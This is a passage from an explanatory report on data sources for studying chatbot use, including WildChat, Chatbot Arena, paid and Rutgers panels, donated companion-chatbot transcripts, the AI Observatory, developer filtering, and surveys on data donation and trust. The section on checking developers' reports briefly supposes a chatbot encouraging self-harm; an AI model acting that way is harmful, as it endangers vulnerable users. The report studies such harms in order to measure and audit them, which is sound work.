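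Because WildChat's transcripts are open, researchers can look for problems that users never reported. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English conversations, excluding explicit and adversarial ones. AI models tagged each message with signals, such as user frustration, and Claude Opus 4.6 used the tags to judge whether each conversation had failed. It judged that 63% had. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong, so a developer who relied on complaints would have missed them.

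That result is partly due to the data, because most of the conversations had only one prompt and so no later message in which the user could complain. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%.

The answers in this release also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Potts and Sudhof knew of no comparable public collection with the latest models, so they ran 2,000 of the old prompts through four newer models. Failures were much less common, but most were still invisible. Rerunning old prompts is a reasonable substitute for new data on single questions, but it can't show how people now behave in a long conversation.

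### Sites that compare models

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the names and uses the votes to rank the models. Students and academics in a group called LMSYS, based mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the site in May 2023.

LMSYS released LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of one million conversations held from April to August 2023. They came from Arena and a demo of Vicuna, LMSYS's own model. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that the dataset covers 25 models and up to 210,000 IP addresses but lacks detail about users. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms.

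People who come to judge models type different things from people who need help. Potts and Sudhof decided against using newer data of this kind because it generally puts users in the role of evaluators, often adversarial ones. Someone who asks for bomb-making instructions may only be testing whether the model refuses, so a count of such requests on Arena would probably overstate how often people make them elsewhere. People who confide in one chatbot for months would hardly appear in Arena's data.

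### Paid panels

A panel can follow the same people over time. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) uses data from 2,626 Americans who shared their ChatGPT or Gemini histories from July to October 2025. Measure Protocol, a company that supplies behavioural data, recruited and paid them. They had sent more than 1.1 million prompts, an average of roughly 420 each.

An exported history can include chats that people wrote before they decided to take part, which should reduce observer bias. Participants can still delete embarrassing chats before exporting, and people who would never sell their conversations are missing from the data.

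Wang and colleagues studied when answers about health and money become hard to follow. In about 84,000 conversations, they looked for users repeating a request or asking for clarification after a misunderstanding. Questions that involved research, comparison or personal analysis led to these problems more often than simple lookups. When answers were short, users repeated themselves less if the vocabulary was varied, but this advantage shrank as answers got longer. The study could not show whether the answers were correct or what people did with them. It also provides little evidence about differences between products, because about 96% of the conversations were with ChatGPT.

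Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt*, which began publishing in October 2026, shows that much larger panels are possible. It draws on 73,852 Americans who shared their ChatGPT conversations, and the published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults from July 2025 to June 2026. Health was the most common main subject, at 10.2% of conversations. But when a classifier counted every conversation about health, including emotional support, the share was 22%. A company could honestly publish either figure, and the choice would give readers very different impressions.

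Users in the panel also rarely checked what they were told, asking for evidence in 0.22% of political conversations and bringing in an outside source in 0.36%.

The two panels also differ. In Wang and colleagues' study, 59% of users had a health conversation in four months, compared with 49% at Rutgers over a year. Different definitions explain some of the gap, but Measure Protocol's panel also seems to have used AI much more heavily. Its members averaged about 150 conversations in four months, compared with about 52 in a year at Rutgers, although the higher figure counts long chats that the researchers split by topic as separate conversations.

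Rutgers publishes only totals. That protects the panel, but other researchers have to accept the university's categories, much as they accept OpenAI's.

Panels can also record users' intentions and reactions, which even complete logs may not reveal. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) recruited 1,058 people through the survey site Prolific to chat with one of 20 models and privately note why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. One person's request for help preparing for a trip looked routine, but their notes showed that they were nervous about travelling abroad. However, each person had two tasks of up to ten minutes each on a research website, and few people are likely to bring a real crisis to a paid task.

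### Donated companion chats

Donation is one of the few ways to study companion chatbots, which people talk to as friends or partners. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) started with 553 transcripts that users had donated, 496 from Character.AI and 57 from Replika. It excluded role-play unconnected to the user's real identity and transcripts too short to be useful, leaving 145.

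The filter kept 47 of the 57 Replika transcripts (82%) but only 98 of the 496 from Character.AI (20%). Removing fiction makes sense in a study of how chatbots respond to real distress, but the Character.AI results exclude most of the transcripts users gave, and role-play is a large part of what that service is for.

The researchers added 386 conversations from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks. An AI model labelled each user message, for example as distress or a request for help, and each reply, for example as advice, a question or a referral. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply.

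When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI, and 30 points more likely than Replika, to offer practical support. Replika was more likely than Character.AI to ask a question. Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions and more often set boundaries or referred them elsewhere.

Chu and colleagues compare the products cautiously because GPT-4.1's users were in a controlled study, while users of the other products chose which chats to donate. The AI model's labels also varied in accuracy. It found only about a third of the replies that human readers classed as pushback, boundaries or referrals, so these protective responses were more common than reported.

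| Collection | Size | Dates | Consent | Custodian | Who is probably missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, first large release | 1,039,785 conversations | April 2023–May 2024 | Two agreements to collection and release | Allen Institute for AI | Less technical users and people who want privacy |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations | April–August 2023 | Website terms | LMSYS | People with long or personal conversations |
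| Measure Protocol panel | 2,626 users | July–October 2025 | Paid opt-in | Measure Protocol | People who would not sell their chats |
| Rutgers panel | 73,852 people | July 2025–June 2026 | Opt-in | Rutgers University | People outside the US, and under-18s in the published figures |
| Companion transcripts | 553 donated, 145 kept | By 2025 | Users chose what to donate | University researchers | People ashamed of their chats, and most role-players |

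### The AI Observatory

In August 2026, Anka Reuel, Shayne Longpre and colleagues combined several such sources in the AI Observatory. It covers 24,521 conversations between about 5,000 people and 52 models from 2023 to 2025. These conversations contain 85,633 prompts with their replies.

MINT Research's *Institutions and Political Economy* (2026) lists the seven sources: WildChat, ShareGPT, AI Archive, shared Grok chats, LMSYS-Chat-1M, Chatbot Arena and the National Internet Observatory. The researchers labelled the conversations with 145 features, such as topic, style of interaction and sensitive content. They released the labels but not the chats. Anyone can therefore use the labels to study new questions, but checking a label's accuracy means going back to the original collection.

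The project applies one set of definitions to several companies' products, which no developer's report does. People used Anthropic's models more for coding, Gemini for socialising and role-play, ChatGPT for homework, and Grok for news and politics. Misinformation was concentrated on Grok.

Some of these differences may come from how the sources collected the chats. Grok users may well be more likely to publicly share a political argument than a recipe, whereas WildChat recorded whatever its users typed. To separate the effect of the product from the effect of the collection method, researchers would need to collect chats from several products in the same way.

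Trends have a similar problem. WildChat conversations became longer and included more small talk between 2023 and 2025, which the researchers interpret as growing use of AI for companionship. But the chatbot's users may also have changed. Once ChatGPT itself offered better models free, people who only wanted a quick answer had less reason to use a research site.

### What the work filter removed

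The researchers also applied Anthropic's method for selecting work-related conversations to their collection, which removed 48% of the conversations. Health or relationships came up in 44.2% of those removed, compared with 31.2% in what MINT Research calls "Anthropic's analysis". The relative gap was much larger for harassment and hate (27.5% compared with 5.66%) and sexual content (16.7% compared with 2.4%).

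It is not entirely clear what the lower figures measure. If they describe the conversations that the filter kept, sexual content appeared in about 9% of the whole collection (0.48 × 16.7% + 0.52 × 2.4%), and an estimate from the filtered data alone would be 2.4%, about a quarter of that. If they come from Anthropic's own data on Claude, part of the gap reflects different users rather than the filter.

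The 48% alone is not evidence of concealment, because any filter for work would remove a large share of conversations. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts about 70% of consumer use outside work. Anthropic built its Economic Index to study the economy, and the January 2026 edition classified 46% of consumer use as work. Anthropic told Guo that its reports address specific questions from its research teams and that independent research matters. OpenAI did not respond to her.

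Anthropic also counted personal use in its June report and noted that people ask for sleep advice in the small hours, according to IANS's *93 pc of AI conversations produce tangible outcomes* (2026).

Leaving out conversations that don't matter to a narrow question becomes misleading when someone uses the results to answer a wider one. An economist can reasonably leave out sexual chats when measuring how AI affects office work. But even if every number was correct, the same figures would be misleading if a company cited them to show that sexual use is rare, or if a minister relied on them to decide whether companion chatbots need regulation. Developers could reduce this risk by stating how many conversations each filter removed and broadly what those conversations were about.

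Filters on users can matter as much as filters on topics. The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's 2025 study excluded under-18s, logged-out users, people who had opted out of training, and deleted or banned accounts. Excluding people who opted out respects their choice, but excluding banned accounts removes many of the people who misused the product most, so the remaining data would understate misuse. A panel could include people who had opted out of training and, in principle, teenagers with their parents' consent, but it is unlikely to recruit many people who use AI for fraud.

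### How Arena became a company

A collection that starts out independent of developers may not stay that way. In April 2025 Arena's founders announced that a company would run the site. A month later the company raised $100 million at a valuation of $600 million, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the University of California's investment office. In January 2026 it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI developers, whose models it also ranks.

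In March 2024, when Arena was a university project, it promised to periodically publish a fifth of its votes, with the prompts and answers. Developers could get some of this data early. Arena, now a company, has continued to publish some data, including about 140,000 votes with their conversations in July 2025. But according to its notice to users, their chats would go to the AI providers and would not necessarily become public.

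Investors did not create this imbalance. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al.), published the same month the founders announced the company, estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, and that 83 openly released models had together received less than a third. Arena disputed parts of the analysis.

If Arena had begun as a non-profit with an asset lock, its founders could not simply have moved the site, its name and its unpublished conversations into a company owned by investors. Depending on the lock, they might still have been able to sell these assets at full market value. They could also have left and built a rival site, since the early data were already public, but they would have had to attract visitors again.

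An asset lock would not have required Arena to publish anything or paid for the models' answers. The founders could have protected researchers more directly by requiring Arena, in its constitution, to publish a fixed share of the data and give no developer more of it than everyone else gets.

Other collections are commercial from the start. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) uses licensed chats held by Aiso, a company that helps brands become more visible in AI answers. The paper's author founded Aiso, discloses this interest, and acknowledges that the study did not check how each record was collected. Aiso has no obvious reason to protect an AI developer, but it has a commercial interest in finding that chatbots influence what people buy.

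### Checking developers' reports

Independent collections are best at showing that something happens. One authentic transcript of a chatbot encouraging self-harm disproves a claim that it never does so. If a topic is common in several collections but missing from a company's report, researchers know to ask the company about it. For example, *AI Fiction in the Wild* notes that recent company reports don't mention erotic or pornographic content.

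They also let outsiders test a classifier on conversations that people can read. Anthropic's pilot showed that this test has limits, because WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, but failure on public chats is still a reason to doubt a classifier.

Published totals are harder to check. Researchers could compare the Rutgers panel with OpenAI's figures for individual ChatGPT plans, since the two cover some of the same months. But they would first have to restrict both to American adults, count either messages or conversations in both, and use the same definitions. Any large gap that remained would be a good reason to investigate, but either source could be wrong.

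Rates of sensitive or harmful use are the main thing these collections cannot estimate. Suppose a fraction p of all users have talked to a chatbot about suicide, and they are r times as likely as other users to join a panel. The panel will then show, on average,

observed share = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

If the true share is 1% and these users are a quarter as likely to join, the panel will show about 0.25%. With 65,689 people, the usual margin of error would be only about 0.04 percentage points, so the estimate would look precise but be only a quarter of the true share. A larger panel would narrow the margin but would not correct the estimate. Weighting the panel by age and sex would not help much either, because people who don't join differ from others of the same age and sex.

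The error can also go the other way. People who have had a disturbing experience with a companion chatbot may be especially keen to donate the transcript, which would put r above 1. Without knowing r, researchers can't tell whether their figure is too high or too low.

Volunteer collections also represent business use and coding agents poorly, because employers often control those records. Changes after a model update are easier to study if the same panel members contribute before and after the update, but only for harms common enough to appear in the panel.

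A developer could help researchers estimate r without handing over any chats. With the panel members' permission, it could run the same classifier on their accounts and on a random sample of other users' accounts, then publish both results. Researchers could use these to correct later panels, as long as the same sorts of people kept joining. An auditor would need to check the developer's sample, because an error in it would carry over into every corrected figure.

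## Surveys of users, researchers and data stewards

Researchers can also ask people how they use AI. Surveys can include people who would never share their chats and people who don't use AI at all, and researchers can run them without a developer's help. If the answers were accurate and detailed enough, a steward might not need logs.

### Workers' answers and chat logs

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) compared the two sources for AI use at work. Their paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, is a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They surveyed 13,920 American workers aged 18 to 64 in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten tasks that a US government database lists as most important for their occupation. They ticked the tasks they did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI.

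The researchers calculated each type of task's share of all the AI use that workers reported. They compared that share with the task's share of chats in data from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the table, 1 would mean that the two sets of shares rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

| Survey compared with | Correlation, 332 task types | Rank correlation, 332 task types | Correlation, 9 broad types |
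|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The companies' data also correlate weakly with each other (only 0.08 between Anthropic and Microsoft), so the correlations near 0.1 do not show that workers misremember what they do.

Much of the disagreement seems to come from how classifiers label chats. Editing written material made up 15.1% of the OpenAI data but 0.1% of the AI use in the survey, and this gap accounts for half of the total squared difference between the two. Only 2.4% of workers have an occupation that lists editing as a separate task, although far more do some editing. A lawyer who uses ChatGPT to tidy up a contract would probably tick "drafting legal documents", while a classifier with only the text would label it editing. Rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the tasks, are less sensitive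 to extreme differences like this one and are noticeably higher.

Even a perfect classifier would not make the two sources match, because they count different things. Bick and colleagues write the number of chats about a task as

chats = ω × a × n

where ω is the task's share of all work, a is the share of workers doing it who use AI for it, and n is the number of chats it takes each time. Suppose two tasks are equally common. For the first, 40% of workers use AI and send two messages each time. For the second, 20% use it and send six. The second task will produce 50% more messages, although half as many workers use AI for it. This matters most for OpenAI's data, which count every message separately.

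The survey's task questions cover only work, and the survey misses any use of AI outside a worker's ten listed tasks. Its respondents came from a paid online panel, although the researchers weighted the answers to match official employment statistics. The logs miss everyone who doesn't use AI, and for most tasks that is more than half of the workers who do them. The logs usually don't show the user's occupation. The OpenAI and Anthropic data in the comparison also left out employers' accounts.

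In a much smaller study, the Delft University of Technology thesis *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, Voncken (2025) surveyed 93 people about their ChatGPT use and invited them to donate their chat exports. The survey answers gave a workable indication of how much people used ChatGPT. But Voncken compared groups and did not link each person's answers to their logs, so the study can't show how accurately any individual reported their use.

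Surveys are a reasonable way to find out how many people use AI and roughly what they use it for. They are much less useful for finding harm, because people can't report a mistake they never noticed, and most of the failures in Potts and Sudhof's WildChat study drew no complaint. A survey would be more useful alongside logs, since panel members could state their occupation and researchers wouldn't need a classifier to guess it.

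### Whom users would trust with their chats

Tran and colleagues asked 300 American ChatGPT users about the privacy of their conversations, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Each person then judged 30 short scenarios in which their chats went to someone else. The recipients included a large technology company, a hospital, a government agency, an insurer, a university researcher and a charity, but not a data trust or a cooperative.

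Who received the data made no detectable difference to how appropriate respondents considered the sharing. On a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral, the ratings for every recipient were within about 1.3 points of those for a hospital. The purpose of the sharing made no detectable difference either, even between personalised advertising and studying the risks of AI.

Participants did care how their chats were shared. Collecting chats without telling them lowered the score by about four points compared with asking first, and leaving in personal details lowered it by two. These effects are small, and people still disliked the idea even with every safeguard in place. With consent, anonymisation and the removal of personal details, the estimated score for sharing all their chats with a hospital to improve AI products was only 41.

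*Understanding People's Willingness to Participate in Human-LLM Conversational Interaction Research Studies* (Alzughbi, Park and Knijnenburg) asked 157 people whether they would join studies that involved talking to an AI system. Anonymisation and explicit consent made people more willing, while longer storage and wider access made them less so. They were no less willing when a company ran the AI system than when a federal body did. They were more willing if the data would be used to train models, which the researchers had not expected. But they were asked about new conversations held for a study, and they might feel differently about sharing years of private chats.

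By contrast, *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Health Data* (Wang, 2026) surveyed 494 people in the United States about donating their medical records. Whether the collector was a non-profit, people's general trust, and whether they had donated data before all mattered more than promises about privacy. Guarantees of auditing showed some promise, even for profit-making collectors.

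The type of data or the method may explain the difference. Half of Tran and colleagues' participants finished the survey within 17.5 minutes, and each of the 30 scenarios had seven details that could change, so some people may have stopped noticing who received the chats. It is therefore still unclear whether more people would share their chats with a charity or a trust than with a company.

DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026) found that only 14% of 1,944 American adults mostly or completely trusted large AI companies with their data, and that about a third of AI users had told a chatbot things they kept from other people. This distrust of AI companies does not show that people would trust a new organisation that wants a copy of their chats. The results are also unweighted, and DuckDuckGo benefits from such worries because it offers a private chatbot service.

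### Agreeing to donate and donating

People are often very willing to donate their data when they don't actually have to give it up. Wildemann and Ambach (2026), in *Trust by Context, Not by Design?*, had 205 Swiss residents ask a chatbot about upcoming ballots, then asked whether they would donate the anonymised conversation to help train an open-source Swiss model. Of these participants, 91.7% agreed, but the donation was only simulated. About half the participants came from LinkedIn, university networks and personal contacts, and another 79 people dropped out.

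So many participants agreed that the experiment could hardly have shown whether better information or more control would persuade more people to agree. But when participants could set conditions, about two-thirds limited the use of their data to academic purposes. Those people might refuse a steward that also served companies or regulators.

Far fewer people agree and then go through with it when the request is real.

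| Study | Data requested | People asked | Agreed | Donated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildemann and Ambach | One short chat with the study's chatbot | 205 Swiss residents | 92% | None (simulated) |
| Keusch and colleagues (2024) | Facebook data | Over 900 German users | About 80% | About 27% |
| Dutch LISS panel | WhatsApp data | 4,800 panel members | 19% | 10% |
| Prolific study | ChatGPT history | 2,884 ChatGPT users | Not reported separately | 27% |

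The German figures come from *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (Zhao, Magu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that only about a third of the willing users completed a donation. The Dutch figures are in *From Surveys to Digital Traces* (Mulder, 2026). The LISS panel is a random sample of the Dutch population, so its 10% rate is probably the best guide to what a steward could expect from the general public. At that rate, building a panel as large as Rutgers University's, which has 65,689 adults, would require inviting about 640,000 people.

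Nearly half of the Dutch panel members who agreed to donate their data never did. Mulder considers the number of steps the main barrier, since people have to request the data, download the file and then donate it. A steward could help people through these steps, but that would not persuade the much larger group who never agreed.

The ChatGPT figure comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), whose participants take paid studies through Prolific. Other users would probably be less willing to donate. In the same study, 312 of 408 eligible donors also used another chatbot or AI service, so one product's history is often an incomplete record of a person's AI use.

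### How donors differ

People who donate their chats differ from those who don't. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) asked Character.AI users to upload their chats after a survey. Users who disclosed more about themselves were more likely to donate, and those with higher well-being were less likely. Unhappy users may therefore be over-represented, though one might expect embarrassment to deter them. The researchers adjusted their results for these differences but could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured.

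In the Prolific study, the researchers later asked 767 people for a second set of records, and 425 supplied them. Those 425 had used ChatGPT about as often as the 342 who did not. But all 767 had already donated their ChatGPT history, so this comparison doesn't cover people who refused the first time.

*How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk on a broader comparison that Ernesto de León made in the Netherlands. About 500 of 4,600 people donated records of their online activity. The donors were older and more educated than the full sample, had better digital skills and trusted science more. The links between people's traits and their online habits were often similar among donors and in the full sample, though a few changed direction.

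That is encouraging for researchers who want to know whether lonely people use chatbots more, but it doesn't solve the problem of estimating how common sensitive conversations are.

### What researchers want and expect

Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator, handles most applications for platform data under the Digital Services Act. Its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) asked researchers what data they wanted and what might stop them from applying. The regulator circulated the survey through research networks from March to May 2025, encouraged people to pass it on, and received 116 responses. Of these, 82% came from universities and 28% from Ireland.

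Of the respondents, 57% expected to request anonymous data about individuals, and 53% individual data with names replaced by codes. Only 45% mentioned aggregate data. More than half (55%) wanted information about how platforms' systems work or how companies govern them, which usage logs alone would not provide.

Of the 27 respondents who had used the companies' own access programmes, two received everything they requested, 16 received part of it and nine received nothing.

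Money was the most common barrier, cited by 58%. Only 16% had full funding for their planned applications. The application process worried 47%, and 43% feared legal, personal or safety repercussions from studying large platforms. A steward could host data and help with paperwork, but it would also need to defend researchers if a company threatened to sue them.

Only 39% of respondents had access to a secure computing environment for sensitive data, and 61% thought a transfer to their own organisation's servers would suit their research. UK Biobank's experience with downloaded records suggests that a steward should refuse most requests to transfer chats this way.

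The researchers greatly overestimated how many applications they would submit, or at least how soon. The 103 who planned to apply within a year expected to submit 448 applications in the first six months. Almost seven months after the portal opened, the coordinators had received 49 in total. The survey probably attracted the keenest researchers, and some may have waited to see how the first applications went. A steward that based its budget on such forecasts would hire far too many staff.

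Coimisiún na Meán called the survey indicative and not a formal scientific study. The survey came more than a year before the Commission designated ChatGPT, and respondents mainly wanted data from TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X. Of the respondents, 42% were mainly interested in elections and public debate, and 3% in physical or mental well-being. Researchers who study chatbots may well have different priorities.

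### The survey of data trust projects

The Open Data Institute and the Aapti Institute, an Indian research organisation, surveyed 45 practitioners and researchers who were developing data trusts and similar bodies. They asked respondents how they carried out the functions of a trust and how they gave the people behind the data a say. They did the survey for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, which summarised it in *Creating real-world data trusts*.

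The summary does not give the number of projects, their maturity or their funders. The 45 respondents were individuals, some of them researchers, so 45 is not a count of working trusts. The summary reports growing agreement about what trusts could contribute, but wide variation in how people were trying to build them. Respondents found it hard to do everything a trust is supposed to do, and the role of the trustees needed further development, as it had after the British pilots.

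The answers probably give a favourable picture of the field. People still working on a data trust are more likely to answer such a survey than people who gave up, and a company that refused to supply data would have had no project to describe. The Open Data Institute had also spent years promoting data trusts, and its former chief executive, Jeni Tennison, co-chaired the working group behind the project. A more useful survey would follow every project from its launch and record whether it received any data, who paid for it and whether it was still operating after five years.
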